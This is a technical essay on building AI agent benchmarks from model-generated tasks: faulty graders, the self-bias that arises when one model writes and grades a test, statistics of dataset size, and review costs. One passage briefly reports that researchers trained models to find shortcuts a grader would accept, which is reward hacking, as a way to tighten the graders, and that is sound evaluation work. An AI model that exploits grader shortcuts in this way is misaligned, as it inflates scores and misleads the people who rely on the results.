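Checking runs that were graded as passes is especially important for generated benchmarks. Many pipelines keep a task only if some agent has solved it, which removes most tasks whose graders reject every solution. The faults that remain are more likely to be graders that accept bad work or reject an unusual but valid approach.

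Statistical signals can help choose which questions to inspect. Truong and colleagues compare the results of many models and flag questions where success doesn't correlate with success on the rest of the test. In the best of nine benchmarks, 84% of the 50 most suspicious questions were faulty. That percentage measures how well the flagging works, not the benchmark's error rate. They recommend using 60 to 80 models. Running one frontier model on EarthVerse's natural disaster tasks costs $2,500 or more, so running 60 would cost at least $150,000. The method also can't flag a task that every model fails, since there is no variation to compare.

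*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several other signals on 373 multiple-choice questions, nine of which experts had labeled as flawed. Each signal found only two to four of the nine.

### What a benchmark paper should report

A statement such as "human reviewers confirmed 98% accuracy" leaves out most of what a reader needs. A paper should report:

- the size of the final dataset, how the researchers drew the sample, and the number checked and found faulty for each type of task, with intervals
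- what counted as a fault, and which of the four parts of a task the reviewers inspected
- how many faults cause false rejections, how many cause false acceptances, and how serious they are
- how many people checked each task, how often they disagreed before discussing it, and what share of planted faults they caught
- which tasks they found faulty, and every model's score with and without those tasks

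When a paper leaves out tasks for other reasons, it can at least give the largest possible effect on scores. Epoch AI drops 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks that do not run reliably on its computers. Dropping them would raise a model's score by at most 3.2 points, if the model solved all the other tasks and none of these. For GPT-5 Mini, the actual difference was 0.1 points.

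## What changes when one model writes the whole test

Faulty tasks can reverse a ranking when a weaker model does unusually well on them, and the model that wrote them is the most likely to do so. If a generator misreads an airline's baggage rule while writing the reference solution, it may misread the rule the same way when it takes the test, and its wrong answer will match the wrong reference. This is one source of self-bias. Using a single generator may also make the tasks resemble one another, because they all reflect one model's tendencies, and it makes the quality and difficulty of the whole set depend on how well that model writes tasks.

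### Measuring self-bias

The most detailed measurement comes from a translation study, *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language direction, and all three then translated every text. The main experiment covers translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, which models handle less well than major languages. All three models translate almost perfectly from Chinese, which leaves little difference to measure.

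Xu and colleagues define a model's self-bias as its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other models' tests:

$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{|M|-1}\sum_{o \neq i}\theta_{i,o}$$

Here $\theta_{i,o}$ is the average rank of model $i$ on the test that model $o$ wrote, graded, or both wrote and graded, and $M$ is the set of models. Rank 1 is best, so a negative figure means a model does better on its own test than on its competitors' tests.

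The experiment had three conditions. In the first, a model wrote the texts and an unrelated scoring program, MetricX-QE, judged the translations. In the second, the texts came from a human-written collection and a model judged the translations. In the third, the same model wrote the texts and judged the translations.

| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
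| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Graded translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Wrote the texts and graded the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Each model ranked itself first when it did both jobs. Claude showed this most clearly, with an average rank of 1.12 on its own test, ahead of Gemini at 1.46 and GPT-4.1 at 1.51. Claude came last on the other two tests, at 1.56 and 1.78. Subtracting the mean of those two ranks from its rank on its own test gives $1.123 - (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = -0.55$.

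When one model did both jobs, self-bias was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Gemini on Kurdish, where the bias was 0.005. For all three models, the combined bias was also significantly larger than the bias from writing alone. That comparison does not show that the writing-only averages differ from zero, and Claude's is small enough that it may not.

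Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound each other. The evidence is mixed, because for Gemini and GPT-4.1, grading alone produced a larger bias than writing and grading together. The texts were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest grading is the bigger problem.

The formula also has a weakness, because it compares a model with peers that may be biased themselves. Suppose three models are equally good and tied models share the better rank. Gemini's test is fair and puts all three first. GPT's test puts GPT first and the other two second, and Claude's test does the same for Claude. Gemini's self-bias is then $1 - 2 = -1$, while GPT's and Claude's are each $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so the only fair test looks the most biased. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure relative preference, not distance from the truth. Their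 results are still good evidence that some of the tests are biased, since three models can't all be the best, but weaker evidence about which ones.

### Why a model does well on its own texts

Xu and colleagues find two causes. One is that a model seems to avoid text it can't translate when it is asked to write the reference translation too. On Bemba, translations of Gemini's texts had an average error score of 2.73 when Gemini also wrote the reference, and 8.49 when it wrote only the text. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4.1 and Claude. A generator that writes both a task and its reference solution could avoid difficult tasks in the same way.

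Self-bias remained when the models wrote only the texts, at −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT-4.1 and −0.763 for Claude on Bemba. Xu and colleagues attribute this to each model's own writing patterns. A model's texts on different topics shared more character sequences with one another than with the other models' texts. In the worst cases, a model got stuck repeating itself, which happened in 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts repeats a single word dozens of times, but Gemini's translation dropped the repetition and ended the sentence sensibly. Gemini was slightly better than the other models at repairing its own texts like this.

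Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though, because none of Claude's texts had this problem and Claude still had the largest bias when it both wrote and graded.

To test the role of variety, Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most similar texts from each model with its 50 least similar. Using the varied texts reduced the bias from writing the test for every model, from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.205 to 0.045 for Claude. When GPT-4.1 also graded, variety made little difference to its bias (−0.280 and −0.265), and the change was not significant.

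Self-bias also depends on the language. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, no self-bias was larger than 0.15 in either direction. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-ended chat prompts and describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's bias was about −0.21 in both languages, almost the same as its −0.22 in Bemba. Most agent tasks are in English, so builders can probably expect less self-bias than in the main experiment, but some may remain.

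Self-bias matters most when the models being compared perform similarly. On Bemba, the three models all ranked three weaker open-weight models in the same order.

### When the answer key repeats the generator's mistakes

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measure self-bias against human-written tests instead of other models' tests. They first divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models:

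$$R = \frac{\text{model's accuracy}}{\text{average accuracy of the reference models}}$$

Self-bias is then the difference between this ratio on the model's own test and on the human-written one:

$$B = R_{\text{own}} - R_{\text{human}}$$

Suppose a model scores 60% on the human-written test, the same as the reference average, so $R_{\text{human}} = 1$. It scores 55% on its own test, where the reference models average 50%, so $R_{\text{own}} = 1.1$ and $B = 0.1$. $B$ is positive even though the model's raw score fell, because the reference average fell further.

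Self-bias averaged 0.103 on mathematics and 0.058 on language understanding across seven generators. To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time. They had each model reword human questions, write questions while another model supplied the answers, or supply the answers to human questions.

| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
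| The model's wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| The model's choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The model's answers, including wrong ones | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The three parts add up to more than the measured total, so the breakdown is approximate, but the answer key is clearly the largest part. A model that gets a question wrong while writing the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and its wrong answer then matches the key and counts as correct.

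These measurements have two weaknesses. OpenAI's o3-mini replaced the human annotators in parts of the breakdown, so its errors affect the results. Some of the models had also seen the human-written test questions in training. These models look unusually strong on the human tests, which makes their self-bias look smaller or even negative.

For agent benchmarks, the finding about answer keys matters more than the one about wording. If a program grades by comparing final states, a model's style can't affect the score, so the grading part of the bias disappears. But the target state can still be wrong because the generator misread the policy. The generator may then pass by repeating its mistake, while an agent that follows the policy fails. A second model that checks the task may make the same mistake.

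### Self-bias on agent tasks

There is less direct evidence on agent tasks. The closest test is *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026), which ran 24 models on 750 tasks involving real online tools. To make each task, one model pursues a goal with the live tools, and a model from a different family turns the record of that run into a request and a list of required effects. A program, rather than a model, then grades each attempt by checking whether it reproduces those effects.

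For 17 of the 24 models, a model from the same family had written some of the tasks. On average, these 17 scored 0.5 percentage points higher on their own family's tasks than on the rest, and the median difference was −0.2. The averages hide some very large differences:

| Model | Own family's tasks | Other tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.2% | 24.0% | +28.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.9% | 46.4% | +25.5 |
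| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 41.8% | −18.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 24.0% | 43.0% | −19.0 |

Judging by the overall scores, GLM-5.1's figure is based on about 115 tasks from its own family, while the figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax-M3 are based on only 25 to 30. Chance could therefore explain much more of the two negative differences than of GLM-5.1's.

The bigger problem is that these comparisons don't account for how hard each family's tasks are. If GLM's tasks were easy for every model, GLM-5.1 would do better on them even without self-bias. A fairer measure is how much a model's lead over the others grows on its own family's tasks. Suppose the other models average 30% on the rest of the benchmark and 55% on GLM's tasks. GLM-5.1's lead would be 16.4 points on the rest and 16.9 on GLM's tasks, so almost all of the 25.5-point difference would come from easier tasks. Similarly, if a family's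 tasks were harder than the rest, they could hide a real advantage.

Task difficulty varies widely between generators. In *EvoProbe*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eight models write six cybersecurity tasks each and then attempt all 48. On tasks by the three GPT models, the other models' average scores were 3.23, 3.97 and 4.20 out of 10. On tasks by each of the other five generators, the averages were at least 6.37. Including the generators' own attempts did not change the order of difficulty, but this is weak evidence about self-bias because each generator is only one of eight solvers. A generator that scored three points above the others on its own tasks would raise the average score on those tasks by less than 0.4.

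Two other benchmarks account for difficulty more carefully, though neither tests agents. *DevBench* (2026), which tests code completion, uses a regression that accounts for the model, the generator's family and the programming language. The remaining same-family effect was small and not statistically significant. In *MultivationBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about people's motives, models from the generator's family scored 5.88 points higher overall because they were stronger, but they had no additional advantage on the model-written tasks. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports differences of −0.53, −0.24 and 2.00 for three families on text tasks and treats them as near zero, but its index doesn't separate family bias from overall strength.

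A conversational benchmark can also depend on one model through the simulated customer, even if a program grades the result. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) points out that agent evaluations typically use only one model in this role. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested the dependence by replacing Claude, which normally plays both the user and the judge, with Gemini-3.1-Pro or GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 came first every time, so its lead did not depend on a Claude model running the conversation. The other two models gave conflicting results:

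- With GPT-5.4 in both roles, GPT-5.4's own score fell by 13.1 points, while the other two models lost an average of 25.0.
- With Gemini-3.1-Pro in both roles, Gemini's score fell by 7.9 points, while the others lost 5.2 each.

GPT-5.4 appears to benefit when models from its own family play the user and the judge, but Gemini doesn't. The two roles changed together, so it isn't clear which one caused the benefit.

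Self-bias seems to be small on average when a program grades agent tasks, but the large differences for individual models remain unexplained. Kamiński and colleagues did not have several model families write tasks from the same recordings, which would have separated the generator's influence from the difficulty of the underlying goal.

### One model's habits in every task

A test can treat all models fairly and still be too narrow. Yuan and colleagues counted the distinct two-word sequences in mathematics benchmarks that seven models generated by the same method. Claude 3.5 Haiku's benchmark had 14,172 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's had 56,985, though longer questions would account for some of that difference. They also plotted the language-understanding questions by meaning and found that the distribution varied by generator. A builder who used only one of these models would probably have covered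 less of the subject than one who used several, and generating more tasks would eventually repeat material instead of adding to it.

In agent tasks, a model's habits include which tools it tends to use. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) compared pairs of models by the tools they used on tasks both had solved. For 14 of the 24 models that could be matched with another from the same company (58%), the model with the most similar tool choices was from that company. If company labels were assigned at random, the figure would be about 11%.

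Shared habits can become self-bias if grading depends on taking a particular route. DynamicMCPBench accepts any listed tool that produces the required effect, but 84.5% of its tool checkpoints list only one. It also replays recorded tool results so that every model gets the same data, and returns an error when a call has no match in the recording. An agent that tends to choose the same tools as the model that made the recording is therefore less likely to fail a checkpoint or get an error. Kamiński and colleagues found that all 67 listed alternatives in their sample were valid, but they did not measure how many valid tools were missing from the lists.

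A grader that compares only final states mostly avoids this problem. It can't correct a narrow choice of tasks, however, because it grades only the tasks that the generator produced.

### Whether stronger models write better tests

If the whole test depends on one model, the obvious choice is the strongest available. Koren and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of generators. They ran IntellAgent, the pipeline that builds customer-service tasks from a company's policy, with five different models. Each wrote 100 airline tasks and 95 retail tasks, for 975 in all. GPT-5.4, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Gemini-2-Flash then judged the tasks on four measures:

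- how well the expected behavior fits the customer's request
- how well it follows the policy
- how many policy rules the customer's requests would break
- what share of the policy's rules at least three tasks challenge in this way

Koren and colleagues sorted the generators into three tiers by ability, with GPT-5.4 and Claude-4.5-Sonnet at the top, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B in the middle, and Llama-3.2-1B at the bottom. This gives eight pairs in which one generator should beat another. All eight were in the expected order for airline tasks, on every measure and with every judge, and an average of 92% were for retail tasks. A random order would get half of them right on average.

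This evidence that better models write better tests is weaker than it looks, because the argument is partly circular. Koren and colleagues wanted to validate their measures, not compare generators, so they assumed that stronger models write better benchmarks and checked whether the measures scored those benchmarks higher. The higher scores can't also establish the assumption, because they might come from something else that strong models do, such as writing longer and more detailed descriptions.

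Some evidence suggests this is happening. Koren and colleagues also scored the human-written airline tasks in τ³-bench, a corrected successor to τ-bench, and those tasks scored about the same as the ones from the two weakest generators. The expected behavior in τ³-bench usually gives only the outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation, while IntellAgent's lists every step. The policy measure deducts points for missing steps, so a short description loses points even when it is correct.

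The judges are another source of circularity, since GPT-5.4 and Claude-4.5-Sonnet each scored a benchmark it had written. This probably isn't the main explanation, because Gemini-2-Flash wrote none of the benchmarks and still put the airline generators in the expected order. It did slightly worse on retail, putting 88% of pairs in order, compared with 94% for each of the other judges.

Koren and colleagues have two pieces of evidence that don't depend on their assumption. The score for fitting the request fell steadily as they swapped the expected behavior between more tasks, and the other three measures fell when they scored tasks against the wrong company's policy. This shows that the measures detect severe mismatches, which are much easier to spot than the subtle faults that remain in a finished benchmark. One author also rated 50 tasks by hand, and these ratings had rank correlations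 of 0.32 to 0.67 with the judges' scores. The analysis pools tasks from all five generators, so it supports the judges' ratings of individual tasks but does not directly show that people prefer the stronger models' benchmarks.

GPT-5.4 probably still writes better tasks than a model with one billion parameters. The comparison is less useful for choosing between two frontier models, which Koren and colleagues put in the same tier. It may also understate how badly a weak generator performs, because GPT-4o completed the final stages of every benchmark. None of the four measures tests whether an agent can solve the task or whether the grader works.

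A model that is better at solving tasks doesn't necessarily write harder ones. In EvoProbe, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored slightly higher as a solver, averaging 6.36 to GPT-5.6-Luna's 6.10, but GPT-5.6-Luna's tasks were much harder for the other models. A builder can find out which model writes harder tasks only by having several models write a small batch and testing the results.

### Using several generators

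The most direct remedy is to divide the writing among several models. Yuan and colleagues' method, Silencer, also changes how the models work together:

1. The generators combine their lists of topics before writing any questions.
2. They reword one another's questions.
3. Each generator sees the others' answers and may correct its own answer key.
4. The final test draws more questions from generators whose results agree with the combined test.

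On mathematics, the first three steps lowered average self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining equal shares of the generators' questions lowered it to 0.022, and the weighting lowered it further, to 0.014. The correlation with model scores on the human-written test rose from 0.79 to 0.94. The full method uses about 30% more tokens.

Most of the improvement therefore comes from mixing questions from different models, and much of that is because each model writes a smaller share of the test. With three generators, each model wrote a third of it. If a model's self-bias on that third stayed at 0.100, its bias on the whole test would be about 0.033, close to the 0.031 that Yuan and colleagues measured. With seven generators, self-bias fell to 0.008.

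Splitting the writing among several generators makes the comparison between them fairer, because each has an advantage on its own share. A model that wrote none of the tasks could still be at a slight disadvantage against all of them. Adding weak generators can also lower the quality of the test. Guo and colleagues faced this trade-off in their second round of tasks, for which they kept only the three generators whose tasks were hardest, all of them GPT models. The new tasks were harder, with the average score falling from 4.07 to 3.59, but they all came from one company's models.

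### Outside graders, exclusions and anchor tasks

If a program can't grade the task, the builder can use a grader from a different family than the generator. This prevents one model from both writing and grading the test, but the new grader may favor models from its own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that the size of this bias varies with the type of task and the quality being judged. The bias can even be negative, as when Llama 3 8B rated the faithfulness of its own answers too harshly. The safest grader comes from a family with no model in the ranking. If every major family has a model in the ranking, a panel is more practical. *iAGENTBENCH* (Dammu, Roosta and colleagues, 2026) uses three models to screen generated questions by majority vote, though any one of them can reject a question for missing evidence or for having more than one answer. The same arrangement could be used to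 grade attempts.

Leaving the generator out of the ranking takes no extra work, and it makes sense to leave out its whole family, since related models have similar habits. But the generator is often one of the models people most want to compare. If several models generate the tasks, a builder can instead rank every model and score each one only on tasks written by other families. When Kamiński and colleagues did this, the order of the 24 models barely changed (rank correlation 0.997), though GLM-5.1 dropped from second to third.

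Excluding each model's own tasks from its score can introduce a new error if some generators write harder tasks than others. Suppose three equally good models, A, B and C, each write a third of the test, and every model passes 30% of A's tasks and 60% of B's and C's. With its own tasks excluded, A scores 60%, while B and C each score 45%. A appears to be 15 points better only because its score leaves out the hard tasks it wrote. Comparing each pair of models on tasks that neither of their families wrote avoids this error, as does a regression like DevBench's.

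The last remedy is to include a small set of human-written tasks, or anchors. If the generator leads the other models by much more on the generated tasks than on the anchors, self-bias is a likely reason. Only this remedy works when a single model wrote all the generated tasks and the builder still wants to rank that model. The anchors need to be unpublished, because models may have already seen published tasks, as happened with the human-written questions Yuan and colleagues used.

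Anchors also take a long time to make. Each correct hand-made recording in AgentHorizon took 11.6 hours, so 100 anchors would take about 1,160 hours at that rate. With 100 anchors and a pass rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error on one model's score is about 10 points. That is precise enough to detect an advantage as large as GLM-5.1's 25.5 points, but not one of two or three points.

A benchmark builder who used several generators can first publish every model's score separately for each generator's tasks. The results already exist, and they let readers see whether a model like GLM-5.1 does well on its own family's tasks because of self-bias or because those tasks are easy for every model.

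## How far the dataset can be enlarged

A set of 100 anchor tasks leaves a margin of error of about 10 points. Adding tasks would narrow it, and a model can write as many as needed. But the value of the extra tasks depends on what kind of error the benchmark already has and whether anyone can check them.

### What extra tasks can fix

Shepard and Salimans (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 to generate the 600 public and more than 600 private tasks in *AutomationBench*. The tasks are based on how customers use Zapier, a service that connects business applications. In one task, two meetings clash, and the agent has to check a spreadsheet to see which has priority, reschedule the other and post a summary to a chat channel. A program then checks the final state of the applications.

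In the April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 9.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6%. Gemini failed 71% of the tasks Opus solved, and Opus failed 70% of the tasks Gemini solved, so their results differed on about 14% of the benchmark. With $n$ independent tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about $\sqrt{0.14/n}$. Confirming their 0.3-point gap at 95% confidence would take roughly 60,000 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 7.6%, 2.3 points behind Opus. If the results of those two models differ about as often, about 1,000 tasks would be enough to confirm that gap.

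More tasks help here because lucky and unlucky results cancel out. Errors that always push a score in the same direction do not cancel. Suppose a model solves half of all sound tasks, and 6% of the benchmark's tasks reject every solution. The model's expected score is $0.94 \times 50\% = 47\%$, and it stays there if the same pipeline writes more tasks with the same fault rate. If $p$ is the expected score and $b$ is the systematic error, the typical total error is

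$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + b^2}$$

| Independent tasks | Random error | Systematic error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 5.8 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 3.0 points | 3.9 points |
| 1,600 | 1.2 points | 3.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 6,400 | 0.6 points | 3.0 points | 3.1 points |

The two errors are equal at $n = p(1-p)/b^2$, which is about 280 tasks in this example. Above that size, a builder usually gains more by repairing faulty tasks than by adding new ones. A larger dataset can even mislead readers, because at 6,400 tasks the 95% interval around the score is 47% ± 1.2 points, which excludes the correct score of 50%.

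Comparing two models removes some of the error from broken tasks, because both models fail them. Self-bias remains, since every new task from the same generator may carry it.

### Reviewer time

Lv and colleagues estimate that their ScaleCUA pipeline can produce about 35,000 candidate desktop tasks a day. At GroundAct's pace of two 3.5-minute reviews per candidate, checking one day's output would take

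$$\frac{35{,}000 \times 2 \times 3.5}{60} \approx 4{,}080 \text{ hours}$$

or about 510 people working for eight hours. Automatic filters would reduce this a lot. Only about one in eight of ScaleCUA's generated tasks reached the final training pool, and at that rate about 64 people could keep up. But a desktop task probably takes more than 3.5 minutes to review.

Without such reviews, faulty graders stay in the dataset. In the expert check of 160 attempts, ScaleCUA's graders were wrong on 10% of attempts in scientific software and 22% in ordinary desktop software. Of the 28 errors, 17 were false rejections and 11 false acceptances.

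Reviewer time is usually the first limit on dataset size for long tasks. At GroundAct's pace and acceptance rate, 500 hours of review would produce about 3,560 released scenarios. If each candidate needs two one-hour reviews and 27.6% pass, as in the illustrative case used for the cost formula, the same 500 hours would produce 69.

### Variants of one scenario

Writing several tasks for each scenario can produce more tasks from the same reviewing budget. GroundAct gets its 16,592 task instances from 1,500 scenarios this way. Because the instances in a scenario share a scene, a model that fails one is more likely to fail the others.

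Suppose $n$ tasks come in groups of $m$, and the results of any two tasks in a group have correlation $\rho$. If a single result has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of a group's results has variance $m\sigma^2(1 + (m-1)\rho)$, compared with $m\sigma^2$ for independent tasks. The average over the whole benchmark is therefore only as precise as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

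independent tasks. For GroundAct, $m$ is about 11.06. Wang and colleagues do not report $\rho$, so the values below are assumptions:

| Assumed correlation $\rho$ | Equivalent number of independent tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16,592 |
| 0.1 | 8,270 |
| 0.3 | 4,130 |
| 0.5 | 2,750 |
| 1 | 1,500 |

Adding variants can't raise the equivalent number above the number of scenarios divided by $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.3$, the ceiling for GroundAct's 1,500 scenarios is 5,000, and its equivalent number would already be 4,130. Doubling the number of instances in each scenario would raise that to about 4,520, while doubling the number of scenarios would raise it to about 8,260.

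A builder can estimate $\rho$ from the results of a few models. When two models are compared, the relevant correlation is that of the differences between their results, which may be smaller than $\rho$.

New scenarios can repeat old ones. Keren and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna for 100 sequences of airline tool calls, and only 56 were distinct. Repetition is likely to be the first limit on dataset size when checking is quick and the domain is small, such as customer service under a single policy with a fixed set of tools.

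### Tasks that are too hard to confirm

A builder who wants harder tasks needs a way to confirm that they are possible. Early models could not always even write the tasks reliably. Qian, Han and colleagues (2024) annotated the 36 escape-room games in *EscapeBench* by hand. When they tried GPT-4 for this, it sometimes overlooked important items and clues. Current models are much stronger, but checking can still remove the hardest tasks.

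*TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens when a person does the checking. It collected 1,145 Python projects whose tests passed with the software libraries of their time but fail with the versions available on July 31, 2025, and the agent has to update the code. People wrote the projects and their tests, and a model only identified Python versions and wrote setup scripts, so this is evidence about checking and not about generated tasks.

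One of the researchers, who had over eight years of Python experience, examined 196 randomly chosen projects and kept 100. The reviewer dropped a project if the errors were only in its tests or if two hours were not enough to fix it. Of the 100, 64 took less than 15 minutes to fix, 30 took up to an hour, and 6 took longer. A two-hour cutoff is reasonable, but it means the verified subset can't contain a problem that would take this reviewer a day.

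The verified projects are also slightly smaller, with a median of 1,335 lines of code compared with 1,655 in the full set. With only 100 projects, chance could explain that difference.

Hints let a generator write tasks that it could not solve unaided and still confirm that they can be solved. In TASTE, Keren and colleagues' pipeline, the checking agent sees the reference tool calls in shuffled order with some details removed. AutomationBench has a separate mode with a hint sheet that names which services to call but leaves out the values. Even the small model Haiku solved around 80–100% of the tasks with this sheet, although no model in the April results reached 10% without it.

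Keren and colleagues tested their checking agent on τ²-bench tasks that other researchers had since corrected or left alone. It accepted 75% of the valid airline tasks and 83% of the valid retail tasks, so it would reject roughly a fifth of a builder's valid candidates, probably the harder ones. Nearly everything it accepted was valid (100% for airline and 97% for retail), but few of the tasks were invalid to begin with. The retail figures imply that it accepted about two of the nine invalid tasks. If half of a generator's candidates were invalid, about a fifth of the tasks accepted by an agent with those error rates would be invalid.

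A hint can also contain the generator's misreading of a policy, and the checking agent will then pass a faulty task. Keren and colleagues read all 15 tasks that no tested model had solved and found them all valid.

For a benchmark meant to challenge frontier models, confirming the tasks may be the first limit, even when the builder has plenty of reviewers.

### Losing access to the generator

A company can raise a model's price, retire it, or restrict what customers do with its output. Some companies' terms forbid using output to develop competing models, which could matter if a builder wants to release spare tasks for training.

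Model retirement is a bigger problem for a benchmark that the builder plans to extend every year, because a different model will have to write the new tasks, and they may not match the old ones. In TASTE, Keren and colleagues had two models make the same basic tasks harder. Gemini 3's versions lowered agents' success rates by 36–55%, and GPT-5.2's lowered them by 16–37%. If a builder switched between these models from one edition to the next, a change in scores could come entirely from the new generator.

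A builder can prepare for this by generating a large reserve of candidates while the model is available and checking them as needed. Generation usually costs much less than review, so an unused reserve wastes little money. The builder can also use an open-weight model, which they can keep permanently, though it may write weaker tasks. If neither is possible, the builder should run several models on both editions and publish the scores separately.

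This matters less when the generator writes less of the benchmark. For example, Fujii and colleagues can produce a new edition of TimeMachine-bench by changing two dates, and many models could write the setup scripts.

### A large set with a verified subset

The most common compromise is to release everything that passes the automatic checks and have people verify part of it. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *TERMINALWORLD* with recordings of command-line sessions that developers had shared on a public website. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each recording into an instruction and a reference solution, and an agent rebuilt the environment and wrote the tests. The tests had to pass on the full solution and fail both when nothing had been done and when steps of the solution were missing.

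| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Recordings collected | 80,870 |
| Suitable recordings | 9,492 |
| Working environments | 5,035 |
| Tasks whose tests passed all trials | 1,530 |
| Tasks verified by the researchers | 200 |

For the verified subset, the researchers ran each reference solution themselves and checked that the parts of the task matched. The best model tested on this subset scored 62.5%.

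The subset is more trustworthy than the full set but less precise. With 200 tasks, the margin of error on a score of 62.5% is about 6.7 points, compared with 2.4 points for 1,530 independent tasks. A builder can get some of that precision back by using both sets:

$$\text{corrected score} = s_{\text{all}} + (c_{\text{sub}} - s_{\text{sub}})$$

Here $s_{\text{all}}$ and $s_{\text{sub}}$ are the model's scores on the full set and the subset before any corrections, and $c_{\text{sub}}$ is its score on the subset after reviewers repair the faulty tasks. The margin falls from 6.7 points to about 3.1 if the repairs change the result on 2% of tasks, but only to about 5.0 if they change 10%, so the unverified tasks are most useful when few of them are faulty.

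This works only if the subset is a random sample. Chu and colleagues selected theirs for diversity, so it can't be used to correct scores on the other 1,330 tasks without further assumptions.

TerminalWorld can grow as people upload more recordings, but fewer than 2% of recordings have become tasks. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would require about 530,000 recordings. Its coverage is also limited, because many recordings are planned demonstrations and the filters remove sessions that use Windows, proprietary software or a full-screen text editor. Even so, the dataset covers much that experts had not thought to include, since 91% of its 1,280 commands do not appear in Terminal-Bench.

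### Checking only a sample

Shepard and Salimans considered it impractical to review every AutomationBench task by hand, so they inspected samples. They also trained models on the benchmark to see how the models would cheat, then tightened the graders. This is a good way to find false acceptances, because training rewards a model for any shortcut that the grader allows. But Shepard and Salimans do not say how many tasks they inspected or how many were faulty, so readers can't estimate the remaining error rate.

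*HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that work with people, reports that three reviewers judged each of 79 sampled scenarios and that 91.1% passed. The 95% interval is about 83% to 96%, so between 4% and 17% of all scenarios would probably fail the same review. Not all of those would be broken, because the reviewers also judged whether a scenario was useful for evaluation.

HAS-Bench's check of a sample took only 237 reviews, and a much larger set would need no more. But reviewers would identify only the faulty tasks in the sample. If 4% to 17% of 1,200 tasks were faulty, about 50 to 200 would remain in the benchmark, most of them unidentified.

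### Planning for variety

TASTE tries to get more out of a fixed number of tasks by choosing tool combinations before it writes the stories. To learn which combinations make sense, it samples sequences of tool calls and has Gemini-3-Flash judge whether each could solve a realistic problem. It keeps separate counts for the plausible and implausible sequences. Leaving out a setting that controls randomness, the probability of choosing tool $t$ after the previous two tools $c$ is

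$$P(t \mid c) \propto \frac{S^+(t \mid c)}{S^-(t \mid c)^{\lambda}}$$

where $S^+$ and $S^-$ are how often $t$ followed $c$ in plausible and implausible sequences, after smoothing, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the implausible ones. Modifying a reservation just after cancelling it, for example, soon becomes unlikely. In the airline domain, this raised the share of valid sequences from 6.7% with random tools to 86.7%.

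Keren and colleagues then sampled 2,000 sequences per domain, grouped similar ones and kept the most central sequence in each group. The resulting 278 tasks cost $725 to generate, or $2.61 each. They cover more than twice as many distinct tool combinations as the original τ²-bench tasks.

TASTE's advantage over asking a strong model directly is less clear. When Keren and colleagues compared it with GPT-6 Luna, 68 of TASTE's 100 sequences were distinct, against 56 for Luna. TASTE also repeated short runs of tools much less often, but the average distance between two sequences was only slightly larger (3.51 versus 3.34).

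Planning coverage this way leaves out rare cases because it takes only the center of each group, and a sequence that Gemini-3-Flash wrongly labels implausible may never appear. Two tasks can also use different tools but test the same policy rule. Keren and colleagues have not yet measured how much the results depend on the model that writes and checks the basic tasks.

### Measuring variety and realism

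Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, offer a way to tell whether a larger set is actually more varied. One of their measures, the Vendi score, starts from a table of similarities between every pair of tasks. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of that table divided by $n$, then

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The score is roughly the number of different tasks in the set. A set of 100 completely different tasks scores 100, and a set containing ten exact copies of each of ten different tasks scores 10. A builder can calculate the score before and after adding a batch, and stop when new batches barely raise it.

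However, a diverse set of tasks can still be nonsense, so SynAE also has a model judge whether each task's tool calls and output fulfill the request. A third group of measures compares the generated tasks with a real dataset, for example by how often each tool is used and whether agents rank in the same order on both. Wang and colleagues tested the framework by damaging existing benchmarks in controlled ways, such as blanking out parts of the instructions and having a model fill them in. They concluded that no single measure is enough to assess a generated dataset.

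The measures can also conflict, since deliberately adding rare cases makes a set more diverse but less like the real data. A builder who is generating tasks because no real data exist can't measure realism this way. The Vendi score depends on how similar the tasks look, but a benchmark's precision depends on how closely the results on those tasks are correlated.

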